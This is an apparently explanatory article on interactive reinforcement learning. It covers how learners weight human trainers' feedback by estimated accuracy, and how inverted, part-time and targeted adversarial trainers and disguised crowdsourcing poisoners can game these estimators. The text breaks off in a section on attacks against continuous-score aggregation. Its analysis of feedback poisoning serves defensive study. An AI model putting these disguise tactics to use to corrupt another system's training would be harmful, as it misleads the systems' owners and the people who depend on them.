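# Telling mistaken human trainers from adversarial ones in interactive reinforcement learning

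## How a learner uses human feedback, and how that feedback can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to raise the numerical score it receives for its actions. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person (the trainer) also judges or advises the program (the learner) while it learns. A good trainer can spare the learner many mistakes, but a bad one can mislead it, so many methods weight each trainer's feedback by an estimate of how often that trainer is right. These methods usually treat wrong feedback as random noise. That assumption suits a person who sometimes presses the wrong button, but it suits an adversary poorly, because an adversary can choose which errors to make and repeat them.

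### One small game

Several papers in this field use a simplified Pac-Man. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. A state describes the game at one moment, including where Pac-Man is, where the ghost is and which way it faces, and which pellets remain. An action is a move up, down, left or right. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The environment reward is the score that the game itself returns: 10 points for a pellet, minus 1 for every time step, plus 500 for clearing the board and minus 500 if the ghost catches Pac-Man.

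The learner needs the policy that earns the most over the whole game, which may not be the one that earns the most on the next move. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), learners picked up the bad habit of taking the pellet in the centre of the board before the other one. This earned 10 points immediately but sometimes left Pac-Man trapped by the ghost. Q-learning, a common method, addresses this problem by keeping a table of the estimated long-run reward for every action in every state. Griffith and colleagues used a variant that also records how uncertain each estimate is, so that the learner can work out the probability that a given move is the best.

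### Three ways for a person to help

In the simplest form of feedback, a trainer marks the learner's last action as right or wrong. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers watch videos of Pac-Man and press "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that such a trainer must be able to judge the task but need not be able to perform it.

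A trainer can also tell the learner which action to take. In *Should I Trust You?*, Love, Ajoodha and Rosman (2021) give the example of a robot that looks after a frail patient and must learn which task fits which situation. A nurse might advise it to call for help when the patient has fallen.

A trainer can also compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Other kinds of feedback include demonstrations and corrections. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) classify feedback along nine dimensions and regard pairwise comparison, the usual choice for training language models, as a very limited part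 of the full range.

### The Advise rule

Griffith and colleagues wrote a rule called Advise, which treats each right/wrong verdict as evidence about whether the move is the best one. Earlier methods instead turned "right" into a bonus and "wrong" into a penalty, and somebody had to tune the size of the bonus by hand for each game.

How strong that evidence is depends on a single number, C, the probability that the trainer's verdict is right. Suppose the trainer has judged the move "left" in some state several times, p times as right and n times as wrong. If left really is the best move, the chance of that record is proportional to C^p × (1−C)^n. If it is not, the chance is proportional to (1−C)^p × C^n. Divide one by the other and only the net count D = p − n survives:

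new odds that the move is right = old odds × (C/(1−C))^D

A trainer with C = 0.8 is right four times for every error, so each net positive verdict multiplies the odds that the move is good by 4, and three multiply them by 64. With C = 0.2, the same three verdicts divide the odds by 64, so the learner treats the praise as strong evidence that the move is bad. At C = 0.5, the factor is 1 for any D, so the feedback has no effect. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) still builds on this rule, in the same odds form.

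The learner multiplies the probabilities in its own policy by the factor. For example, experience so far in one state might put the probability of being the best move at 0.4 for up, 0.3 for down, 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right. A trainer with C = 0.8 has given left three more positive verdicts than negative ones and has not commented on the other moves. Left's weight becomes 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, and the other weights stay the same. After the learner rescales the four weights to sum to one, left has a probability of about 94%. With C = 0.2, left's probability would have dropped to about 0.4%.

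The factor has no upper limit. Ten net verdicts at C = 0.8 multiply the odds by about a million. Griffith and colleagues consider this a strength, since enough feedback from any trainer whose C differs from 0.5 should eventually lead the learner to the best move, even if the trainer is often wrong. In their tests with simulated trainers, on a scale where 0 is the unaided learner and 1 is the maximum, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man with flawless feedback after every move and 0.21 with C = 0.55.

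### What has to be true for the rule to work

For this arithmetic, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer but that noise garbles some of the messages on the way to the learner, so each error is independent of the last. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is an approximation, because a person who has misjudged a move once may well misjudge it again. When that happens, the calculation soon overstates the evidence. If a trainer forms one opinion of a move and repeats it three times, the three verdicts together justify a factor of only 4, the same as a single verdict, but the learner applies 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

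Advise also uses the same C for every state. Love and colleagues make this assumption for action advice, and assume that a trainer's reliability stays constant from one trial to the next. They acknowledge that both assumptions have limits. Reliability can vary between states because nurses and orderlies know about different things, and it can change between trials because people get tired.

Griffith and colleagues' learner must be given the value of C in advance, though later methods estimate it from the feedback. When the trainer's true C was 0.8, a guess of 0.55 lost nearly all the benefit of the feedback. A guess of 1.0 sped up learning in both of their games, but they warn that overestimates can leave the learner with a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

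The rule still worked with people who were trying to help. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for all 26 volunteers. With their feedback, the learner averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 with no teacher. These results don't show how well the rule works with someone who isn't trying to help.

Action advice follows similar logic, but an adviser who is always wrong is far less useful than a judge who always confuses "right" and "wrong". The learner only has to reverse the judge's verdicts. Love and colleagues assume that an adviser who errs picks at random among the remaining actions. With four actions available, an adviser no better than chance is then right one time in four, and one who is always wrong rules out only one action.

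### Comparisons when the game keeps no score

Some tasks have no environment reward at all. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, so that its scores predicted which clip a person would choose. They then trained the learner to earn a high score from the reward model. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

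P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R(A) is the total reward of behaviour A, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex process, not a claim that human values are literally logistic.

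The formula also models human error, but differently from Advise. Under Advise, a trainer with C = 0.8 makes mistakes as often beside the ghost as in an empty corner. Under the logistic model, most errors occur in close calls, and a person almost never prefers a disastrous clip to a good one. Because people make some errors however obvious the answer is, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct choice at 95%. Neither model can represent a trainer who judges minor choices correctly but gets important ones wrong.

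A score also helps the learner correct for poor feedback. In Pac-Man, the learner receives the penalty of 500 whatever the trainer pressed, and Cederborg and colleagues report that Q-learning always found an optimal policy on their boards, so poor feedback from their fixed recordings could only slow learning. A learner that has only comparisons gets no such correction, because the trainer's choices are its only source of information about what the task is.

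### Mistaken, inverted and targeted trainers

A mistaken trainer tries to help but is sometimes wrong. The errors may be random, such as pressing "b" instead of "c" by accident. Even random errors can make advice much less useful. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), advice that was right 95% of the time helped about as much as perfect advice, but when it was right only 80% of the time, the learner did about as well as it did without advice.

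Honest errors can also form a pattern. In Cederborg and colleagues' game, the ghost never turns back onto the square it has just left, so Pac-Man can safely follow right behind it. A trainer who has not noticed this will mark that move as wrong every time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a related case, in which a person overrates the learner's skill and so prefers a risky move that would be a good choice for a competent player. The learner is not competent enough, so it loses more often than it wins.

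An inverted trainer is wrong more often than right everywhere on the board. The simplest example is someone who presses "b" for good moves and "c" for bad ones. This person may be a saboteur or may have misread the instructions, but in either case the learner should reverse the feedback. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* by multiplying the reward difference in the comparison formula by a trust value for each trainer. The learner follows a trainer whose value is positive, ignores one whose value is near zero, and reverses the choices of one whose value is negative.

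A targeted trainer is an adversary who gives correct feedback in most situations and deliberately wrong feedback in a chosen few. On the Pac-Man board, this trainer praises good moves and criticises poor ones until the ghost is one square away and only one move escapes it, then marks the move into the ghost as right. Love and colleagues describe such an expert, who sabotages the learner by giving correct advice in low-reward states and incorrect advice in high-reward states, and they note that this case breaks their assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise to several trainers but leaves detecting a trainer who becomes unreliable only in certain situations to future work.

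### Malice and disagreement

Some trainers have a goal other than maximizing the game's score. For example, a trainer who would rather see Pac-Man keep well away from the ghost than finish quickly might mark every dash for a nearby pellet as wrong. Many of these judgments are errors if measured by the game's score, but they are all consistent with the trainer's goal, and the trainer isn't trying to mislead anyone.

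A simulated teacher built by Cederborg and colleagues repeatedly gave false feedback in the same states, although it had no malicious intent. It was based on one policy that always wins, and it marked any departure from that policy as bad, including moves that would have won the game by another route. With this teacher, the learner scored 444 and 372 points on the two boards, less than it did with the human volunteers, who could approve of several good strategies.

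Without an environment reward, it is harder to say who is in error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which is disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which is disagreement caused by people's own beliefs and experience. It recommends that researchers fix the noise and keep the signal. Malice differs from both, because a malicious trainer knows, at least roughly, what the learner's owner wants and gives feedback to produce something different. Feedback is accurate only relative to somebody's goal, and C alone does not show why a verdict was wrong.

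C also doesn't measure where the errors fall. Suppose two trainers each judge 95 moves in 100 correctly. One slips at random, mostly in open parts of the board where a bad move loses a point or two, and will probably judge the same move correctly next time. The other saves all five errors for squares beside the ghost, where one bad move can lose 500 points, and repeats them on every visit. Advise multiplies the odds by 19 for each net positive verdict from either trainer. This leaves open whether anything in the feedback itself would let the learner tell them apart.

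## The view that an adversary is a trainer with accuracy below one half

A person who answers every yes/no question wrongly is as informative as one who answers every question correctly, if the listener knows which of the two is answering. Some researchers therefore treat an adversary as a trainer whose accuracy, C, is below one half. On this view, the learner can estimate C for each trainer and apply the Advise rule without a separate theory of malice, because the rule treats feedback from a trainer with C below one half as evidence for the opposite of what the trainer said.

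### Why a consistent liar is useful

If a move is as likely to be right as wrong, one bit of information is enough to settle which it is. A verdict from a trainer with C = 0.8 then provides about 0.28 bits, and so does a verdict from a trainer with C = 0.2. A verdict from a trainer with C = 0.55 provides only about 0.007 bits, so a trainer who usually lies gives nearly 40 times as much information per verdict as a well-meaning trainer who is right only slightly more than half the time.

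The best argument for the view assumes that a saboteur must pick one level of accuracy and keep to it everywhere, and that the learner knows this level. The most harmful choice is then C = 0.5, which has the same effect as giving no feedback, so the saboteur can withhold help but cannot mislead the learner.

Research on crowdsourced labelling supports the same idea. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) describes two versions of a method that combines a crowd's labels with an expert's labels for a sample of the items. The earlier version gives less weight to both random and malicious labellers. The later version still gives random labellers little weight, but it corrects malicious labellers' answers and gives the corrected answers heavy weight.

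The same correction can also be applied to comparisons. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each person an accuracy that can be negative, and describes someone with a large negative value as accurate but adversarial. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole and Agarwal (2026) estimate each worker's competence together with the scores of the items being compared. They report that their method is robust to adversarial workers and spammers.

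### Estimating C without an answer key

To score a trainer, the learner has to know which moves are right, but it needs the trainer to learn that. Yamagata and colleagues address this with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two estimates until they stop changing. The estimates here are C and P, the probability that a given move is the best one in its state.

The calculation begins with one move in one state, which the trainer has marked right p times and wrong n times. The learner starts from C = 0.5. To get P, it takes the probability that its own policy gives the move and applies the Advise rule with the current C. It then updates C:

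new C = (P × p + (1 − P) × n) / (p + n)

The numerator is the expected number of correct verdicts. Each "right" verdict adds the probability that the move is the best one, and each "wrong" verdict adds the probability that it isn't.

For example, suppose the policy gives "left" a probability of 70%, and the trainer has marked it right once and wrong three times. At C = 0.5 the verdicts don't affect P, the probability that left is a good move, so P is 0.7 and the new estimate of the trainer's accuracy, C, is (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) / 4 = 0.4. Because C is now below one half, the trainer's criticism raises P to 0.84, which lowers C to 0.33. With further updates, P converges to about 0.94 and C to about 0.28. The learner therefore treats left as a good move and the trainer as usually wrong about it.

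If the policy had given left a probability of 30%, the same four verdicts would have produced a C of 0.72. The learner's policy therefore determines whether the trainer looks honest or inverted. Q-learning derives that policy from the environment reward, so the trainer is ultimately judged against the game's score. Early in training, however, the policy is a poor standard. A learner that has fallen into the habit of taking the centre pellet first would assign a lower C to a trainer who objected to it.

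The formula can also underrate honest trainers, because it assumes that each state has only one best move. Suppose two moves are equally good and the policy gives each of them 45%. A trainer who praises both will get an estimate below one half for each. This could happen with human volunteers like Cederborg and colleagues', but not with Yamagata and colleagues' simulated trainers, which each recognised a single best move per state.

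Small samples also cause problems. If the trainer has praised a move only once and the policy gives that move a probability of 70%, each round of the calculation raises both P and C, and C eventually rises to 1. At a probability of 30%, C falls to 0.

### From single moves to a whole trainer

The next step smooths out these extremes by averaging the estimates for individual moves into one C per trainer. Each time the learner makes a move, it shifts the trainer's overall C part of the way toward the estimate for that move:

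new overall C = old overall C + α × (estimate for this move − old overall C)

Yamagata and colleagues make the fraction α larger in states where the trainer has given more feedback and where the learner's reward estimates are further from zero, treating both as rough signs that an estimate is dependable. They also reduce the weight of past evidence by 2% at each update, partly because a trainer's accuracy may change. If every estimate were equally dependable, α would settle at about 2%, and the last 50 visits would make up nearly two-thirds of the average. Since the average covers only the moves that the learner makes, it mostly reflects common situations.

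*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) applied a first version of this estimator to a wristband that helps to recognise what its wearer is doing. The learner chose between low-power and high-power processing of the wristband's data, and infrared motion sensors and depth cameras around the home served as the trainers. The estimated C rose during training because the learner came to agree with the sensors, not because the sensors became more accurate. C therefore measures a trainer's agreement with the learner, and it becomes a measure of accuracy only once the learner has a fairly good policy.

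With several trainers, the learner multiplies their Advise factors together. If a trainer with C = 0.8 marks a move right and a trainer with C = 0.2 marks it wrong, each judgment multiplies the odds that the move is good by 4, for a combined factor of 16. If both mark it right, their factors cancel and the odds stay the same.

Multiplying is correct only if the trainers err independently once the right answer is fixed. Adversaries who coordinate their answers break this condition, so five colluders who agree on the same false answer would count as five separate pieces of evidence. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that such collusion can be particularly harmful to methods that assume independence.

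### Eight trainers in Pac-Man

Yamagata and colleagues tested the estimator on the five-by-five Pac-Man board. They trained a program with Q-learning for 10,000 games, until it always cleared the board, and treated its choices as the correct actions. They then simulated eight trainers whose feedback was based on these choices but was wrong at different rates, with true C values ranging from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer gave feedback on 20% of the steps.

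Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games each, all eight estimates converged to the true values. The learner that estimated C earned more than either a Q-learner without feedback or a learner that assumed C = 0.8 for everybody. It learned nearly as fast as a learner that had the true values from the start.

We can roughly estimate how much of this gain comes from reversing the bad trainers. On average, a verdict from a trainer with known accuracy C moves the log odds toward the truth by (2C − 1) × ln(C / (1 − C)), so a trainer with C = 0.2 provides as much evidence as one with C = 0.8. If the eight trainers' accuracies were evenly spaced, the three below one half would supply about 29% of the evidence, and a learner that ignored them would lose that share. A learner that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer would collect only about a quarter of the total, because the three bad trainers would cancel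 much of the good advice.

Yamagata and colleagues also tested trainers one at a time. Learning was faster the further C was from one half in either direction, and C = 0.2 gave very similar results to C = 0.8. When they fixed the learner's C at 0.8 whatever the trainer's true accuracy, performance suffered severely. This follows from the Advise rule. A trainer with a true C of 0.2 who judges the best move ten times will, on average, mark it wrong eight times and right twice, for a net count of −6. A learner that assumes a C of 0.8 then divides the odds that the move is good by 4^6, or 4,096.

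Yamagata and colleagues suggest that a low estimate of C can also prompt the people running the system to speak to the trainer or check whether they have set up the reward badly. If the environment reward is wrong, a trainer who knows what the owner wants will disagree with the learner and may look inverted.

### A prior for C, and better questions

The 2025 successor by Erskine and colleagues replaces expectation-maximisation with variational inference, which estimates a range of plausible values for C instead of a single best one. It also pools each trainer's verdicts across all moves, so a single verdict no longer sends an estimate to 0 or 1. The learner starts with a prior, which is an assumption about C made before any feedback arrives. In the experiments, the prior was equivalent to each trainer having already given 90 correct verdicts and 10 incorrect ones.

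This prior protects honest trainers from early bad luck, but it also makes the learner slower to detect inverted ones. Even if the learner could already tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, its estimate would fall below one half only after more than 130 verdicts from a trainer with a true C of 0.2, or more than 200 from one with a true C of 0.3. Until then, the learner would follow the trainer when it should do the opposite.

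Erskine and colleagues compared this estimator with a fixed C of 0.8 in Pac-Man, using trainers whose true C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The learner that estimated C did well with all of them, while the learner with the fixed value did poorly whenever that value was wrong. The fixed value gave the best result of all when it was correct, so estimating C worsens performance when the trainer's accuracy is already known.

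They also changed the learner so that, after each game, it requests feedback on the moves it is least certain about. With four trainers, whose C values were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, this learner scored 661 in Pac-Man on a measure that rewards fast learning. It scored 632 when it asked about randomly chosen moves and 547 with no feedback. In Taxi, a game with many good routes, choosing moves by uncertainty made almost no difference.

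The most realistic test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the learner sets insulin doses. Five simulated trainers, one of them with C = 0.3, gave feedback. During training, a virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 89% of the time when the learner chose its questions, 80% when it asked random questions, and 61% when it received no feedback. These figures mainly measure the value of asking good questions, since both learners with feedback had the same mix of trainers. Erskine and colleagues write that any real-world use would require testing against adversarial teachers.

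### Using the crowd as the standard

Both of these estimators use the environment reward to tell which trainers are right. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, study the case where the learner has no such reward and must judge trainers against one another.

The system gives each trainer a trust score between 0 and 1, which plays the role of C. With a starting assumption of 0.5, a trainer with a units of evidence in their favour and b units against has a score of (a + 1) / (a + b + 2). A newcomer therefore has a score of 0.5, and a trainer with 8 units for and 2 against has 0.75. After each move, the system combines the trainers' verdicts to decide whether the move was right. It then raises the scores of trainers who agreed with the decision and lowers the scores of those who did not. A confident decision changes the scores more than a narrow one.

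As the system gathers evidence, it shifts from relying mostly on a weighted vote to relying more on multiplying probabilities, as Advise does. In the weighted vote, a distrusted trainer's verdict counts for little, but still in the direction the trainer intended. Multiplying probabilities makes a verdict count in the opposite direction if the trainer's score is below 0.5, so the system reverses a trainer's verdicts only once it has some grounds for doing so.

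Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 yes/no questions with 50 simulated trainers, each of whom answered about a tenth of them. The combined method was more accurate than simple voting, weighted voting or multiplication alone in almost every setting. The main exception was that voting did slightly better when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. In a grid world with cliffs and five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the learner got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% when it learned from a single trainer.

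The system can judge trainers this way only if the group is usually right. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers are more accurate than random guessing. A trainer who is right when most others are wrong loses trust, and no one could detect the mistake from the scores alone.

### Trust values that can go below zero

A learner that has only comparisons between clips must work out the reward and the reliability of its trainers at the same time. The method that Hosseini and colleagues propose, TriTrust-PBRL, learns the reward model together with each trainer's trust value, written t in the logistic formula:

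P(the trainer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t × (R(A) − R(B))))

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, a trainer with t = −1 prefers A only 27% of the time. An inverted trainer's choices fit the formula as well as a reliable trainer's, so the reward model can learn from both.

The learner finds t by gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly nudges the value in whatever direction makes the trainer's observed choices more probable. For one comparison, the nudge is proportional to

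(y − P) × (R(A) − R(B))

where y is 1 if the trainer chose A and 0 if the trainer chose B. Suppose A scores two points higher than B and t starts at 0, so that P is 0.5. A trainer who chooses A gets a nudge of (1 − 0.5) × 2 = +1. A trainer who chooses B gets a nudge of −1. Someone who keeps choosing the better clip therefore drifts upward, and someone who keeps choosing the worse one drifts below zero.

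For a trainer who chooses at random, the nudges at t = 0 cancel out. If t has drifted to 0.5, P becomes 0.73, and the nudge is +0.54 when the trainer picks A and −1.46 when they pick B. The average is negative, so t moves back toward zero. Hosseini and colleagues prove that t does this from any starting value, but only on average and with the reward scores held fixed. In practice, the learner updates t from small batches of comparisons while the reward scores are also changing.

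A trainer is classed as reliable or inverted only by comparison with the current scores from the reward model, R. At the start, the model gives all clips the same score and all trainers the same trust, so the first updates are close to a majority vote. The method therefore needs reliable trainers to outnumber inverted ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also had to modify the basic formula before it worked well. They keep every trust value between −1 and 1 and rescale the values so that at least one trainer always has full strength. They also reduce the influence of trainers whose trust is near zero, because random answers otherwise kept affecting the reward model. On a simulated walking task with two reliable trainers, two random ones and one inverted one, the full method earned a return of about 950, but it levelled off at about 550 without the reduction for near-zero trust.

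Hosseini and colleagues also tested a C-style version of their method on that walking task. It kept the same reward network but gave each trainer a fixed probability of reporting the right answer, as Advise does. This version can also represent reliable, random and inverted trainers. It learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 and dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training.

### Robot tasks with one inverted trainer in four

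The main experiments used simulated robots and four simulated trainers, three reliable and one inverted. Each trainer judged a different set of clips, so the learner could not identify the inverted trainer by comparing answers to the same question. Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust on PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons and treats all trainers alike. They also tested RIME, which identifies comparisons that look like errors and limits their influence, and MCP, which blends comparisons together to weaken the effect of bad ones.

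On Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task that gives few signs of progress before success, TriTrust reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a learner with access to the true reward. PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero, and RIME levelled off at roughly half of TriTrust's rate. On a door-opening task, TriTrust kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. On Cheetah-Run, in which a simulated animal must run fast, TriTrust earned a return of about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best of the other methods.

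When a random trainer replaced the inverted one, all the methods learned Sweep-Into and the gaps between them narrowed across the tasks. An inverted trainer does far more damage than a random one to a learner that cannot reverse feedback. The experiment favours TriTrust, though, because RIME and MCP look for bad comparisons rather than bad trainers. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that those methods were not designed for a consistently inverted trainer.

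The walking task provides the most direct evidence that an inverted trainer can help the learner. With two reliable trainers, two random ones and one inverted one, the learner earned a return of 533 after 500 comparisons. When a third random trainer took the place of the inverted one, the return was 263. Across the four comparable pairs of groups, replacing a random trainer with an inverted one raised the early return by 98 points on average, with an increase in three of the four. The average advantage shrank to 36 points at 1,000 comparisons and had disappeared by 3,000. Each group had only five runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction matches the prediction from the information argument.

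### Adversaries who lie part of the time

Hosseini and colleagues also tested weaker adversaries in a synthetic setting with a known true reward and no robot to control. Three trainers were reliable. The fourth was either an inverted trainer whose choices depended less strongly on the true reward, or a part-time adversary who reversed the true preference on each comparison with probability 25% or 50% and otherwise behaved like a reliable trainer.

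The reward model learned the right ranking in all 200 runs of every version. The weaker inverted trainers received negative trust in proportion to how consistently they opposed the true reward. The part-time adversary who lied half the time ended up with trust near zero, and the one who lied a quarter of the time ended up with slightly positive trust, so the learner reduced their influence but did not reverse their answers.

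This is the correct response for a method with one trust value per trainer. A trainer who lies on a random half of the comparisons provides no usable information on average. One who lies on a random quarter is still right more often than wrong, so reversing all their answers would make them less accurate. These lies also do little lasting damage, because they fall on every kind of comparison and the honest answers outnumber them. But the slightly positive score makes a trainer who deliberately lies a quarter of the time look like an honest but careless one.

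### One number per trainer

All of these results come from simulated trainers, except those from the sensors in the 2019 experiment. A program computed or looked up the right answer, and a random process determined whether it was passed on, so each trainer had a stable accuracy that the estimator could find. Erskine and colleagues plan to collect data from people in future work, and Hosseini and colleagues state that they collected only simulated preferences.

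The methods also summarise each trainer with a single value. Hosseini and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave context-dependent trust to future work. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, but splitting the feedback leaves less evidence for each estimate. A trainer who comments on 20% of steps gives about two verdicts over ten visits to a state, and expectation-maximisation can push an estimate based on so few to 0 or 1.

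The adversaries in these experiments are equally simple, being either wrong more often than right in every state or dishonest at random moments. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* states that negative accuracy describes only adversarial users who want the final ranking reversed. A saboteur may have a narrower aim, such as getting Pac-Man caught in one corner of the board, but none of the experiments included a trainer who chose which states to lie in.

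## The view that a careful adversary will be rated reliable

An accuracy estimate measures how often a trainer has agreed with the learner or with other trainers, but doesn't measure how much harm each disagreement did. An adversary who understands this can give false feedback only in the few situations that matter to their plan and correct feedback everywhere else. They will then earn a high rating, which under the Advise rule gives their feedback more weight than that of honest trainers who are less accurate overall.

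### Two trainers with C = 0.95

Suppose that a task has 100 states and the learner visits them equally often. In 95 of them, acting on wrong feedback costs 1. In the other five, the critical states, it costs 100. An honest trainer errs at random on 5% of visits, wherever they fall. A learner that follows this trainer through all 100 states once can expect to lose

0.05 × (95 × 1 + 5 × 100) = 29.75

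A targeted trainer is always right in the 95 ordinary states and always wrong in the five critical ones. Following this trainer leads to a loss of 5 × 100 = 500, nearly 17 times the loss from following the other trainer. Both trainers are right on 95% of visits, so an estimator that averages over visits gives each of them C = 0.95.

The rating matters most when trainers disagree. The logarithm of the Advise factor, C/(1 − C), is a weight that can be added across trainers. A verdict has a weight of ln 19 = 2.94 from a trainer with C = 0.95 and ln 4 = 1.39 from one with C = 0.8. Suppose two honest trainers with C = 0.8 approve the right move in a critical state and the targeted trainer, with C = 0.95, rejects it. The honest trainers' combined weight is 2.77, which is less than 2.94, so a learner that starts from even odds puts the probability that the move is right at 46%.

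Repeated visits make this worse. The honest trainers are wrong one time in five, so each one's net count grows by only 0.6 per visit on average, while the targeted trainer's false count grows by 1. After ten visits, the learner's odds against the right move will typically exceed 300,000 to 1. It would take four honest trainers with C = 0.8 to outweigh this adversary in the long run.

The estimator that Yamagata and colleagues use gives more weight to states where the learner's reward estimates are further from zero. This could lower the targeted trainer's rating, but the critical states would need 19 times the weight of the ordinary ones to bring it down to one half. In Pac-Man, critical and ordinary states would probably get about the same weight, because the method adds up absolute values, and a move that leads to a win is worth nearly +500 while a fatal one is worth about −500.

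### Lying after a good record

An adversary can also help until the learner trusts them, then start lying everywhere. How quickly their rating then falls depends on the averaging rule. Yamagata and colleagues' rule discounts past evidence by 2% at each update. If every estimate starts with the same weight, past evidence eventually counts 50 times as much as the newest estimate, so α, the newest estimate's share of the overall C, settles at 1/51.

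Suppose the trainer has a rating of 0.95 when the lying starts, and every estimate from then on is zero. After n updates, the rating is

C = 0.95 × (50/51)ⁿ

This gives a rating of 0.504 after 32 updates and 0.494 after 33, so for 33 moves the learner treats a trainer who is always wrong as more often right than wrong. If all of those moves were in critical states and the learner followed the trainer each time, the total loss would be 3,300. The trainer's influence shrinks over those moves, though, and the rating is already below 0.8 after nine updates.

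Estimates of zero are the best case for the learner. Yamagata and colleagues' method keeps the old verdicts on each move, so past honesty continues to count. If the trainer has already judged a move correctly ten times, one false verdict lowers the estimate for that move only to about 0.91, even when the learner knows the right answer. Ten false verdicts would lower it to one half. After a long honest period, a learner that never discounted old evidence would be even slower to lower its estimate, because it would take one false verdict to cancel each correct verdict in the trainer's record.

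When the rating finally falls below one half, the learner misreads the honest part of the trainer's record, because it applies the current C to all of it. Five earlier approvals of a good move, which once multiplied its odds by 19⁵, multiply them by 0.13 at C = 0.4, so they now count against the move. An adversary who lies only in the five critical states never triggers this reversal, because their rating settles at 0.95.

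### Disguise in crowdsourced labelling

These calculations show what an adversary could do in principle, and research on crowdsourced labelling has tested the idea against estimators of the same kind. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on the Dawid–Skene model, a widely used method for combining workers' answers, in *Attack under Disguise*. The model gives each worker two accuracies, one for items whose true label is 1 and one for items whose true label is 0. Like Yamagata and colleagues' method, it uses expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating the items' labels and estimating the workers' accuracies.

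The obvious attack is for malicious workers to disagree with everybody else on every item. That may be the best strategy against a simple majority vote, but the Dawid–Skene model soon gives such workers a low accuracy. *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* also describes this behaviour as easy for reliability models to detect. Miao and colleagues therefore designed workers who choose their answers to maximise

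(number of items whose final label changes) + λ × (sum of the malicious workers' estimated accuracies)

where λ sets how much the attacker values a good reputation compared with immediate damage. The attacker proposes a set of answers, runs the Dawid–Skene estimation to see what would happen, adjusts the answers in the direction that raises the total, and repeats. The best plan has the malicious workers agree with the honest majority on items that they could not overturn anyway, which raises their estimated accuracy for use on the more vulnerable items.

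For example, suppose five honest workers, each rated 0.7, label every item, and each vote has a weight of 0.85. When all five agree, their total is 4.24, and a single malicious worker loses nothing by joining them. When they split three to two, the majority leads by only 0.85, and a malicious worker who has reached a rating of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and can reverse the result alone. If the same worker had disagreed on every item and ended up with a rating of 0.3, their vote against the majority would have counted for it.

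A successful lie can even improve the liar's rating. Once the lie has flipped the label, the next round of estimation counts the malicious worker as right and the three honest workers as wrong. An environment reward gives a learner some protection against this, but a system like Guo and colleagues' has no such protection because it judges trainers against one another.

Miao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the aggregation method and every honest worker's labels. They justify this as a worst-case test, and suggest that an attacker might get the labels by eavesdropping on the workers' communications. They tested the attack on real crowdsourcing datasets and report that it worked as intended. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* applies a similar disguise to workers who submit sensor readings, and reports good results on a real sensing system. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing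 Under Data Poisoning* describes the same pattern, in which attackers answer reliably on some tasks and wrongly on the ones they target.

### One malicious answer per document

The clearest figures come from Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, who studied answers on a continuous scale. One of their datasets has 38 workers scoring the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten workers per text. They attacked two aggregation methods that give more weight to workers who stay close to the consensus. In one of these, called CRH, the weight is

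weight = ln (all workers' total squared distance from the consensus / this worker's squared distance)

A worker responsible for 5% of the total disagreement has a weight of 3.0, and one responsible for 1% has a weight of 4.6.

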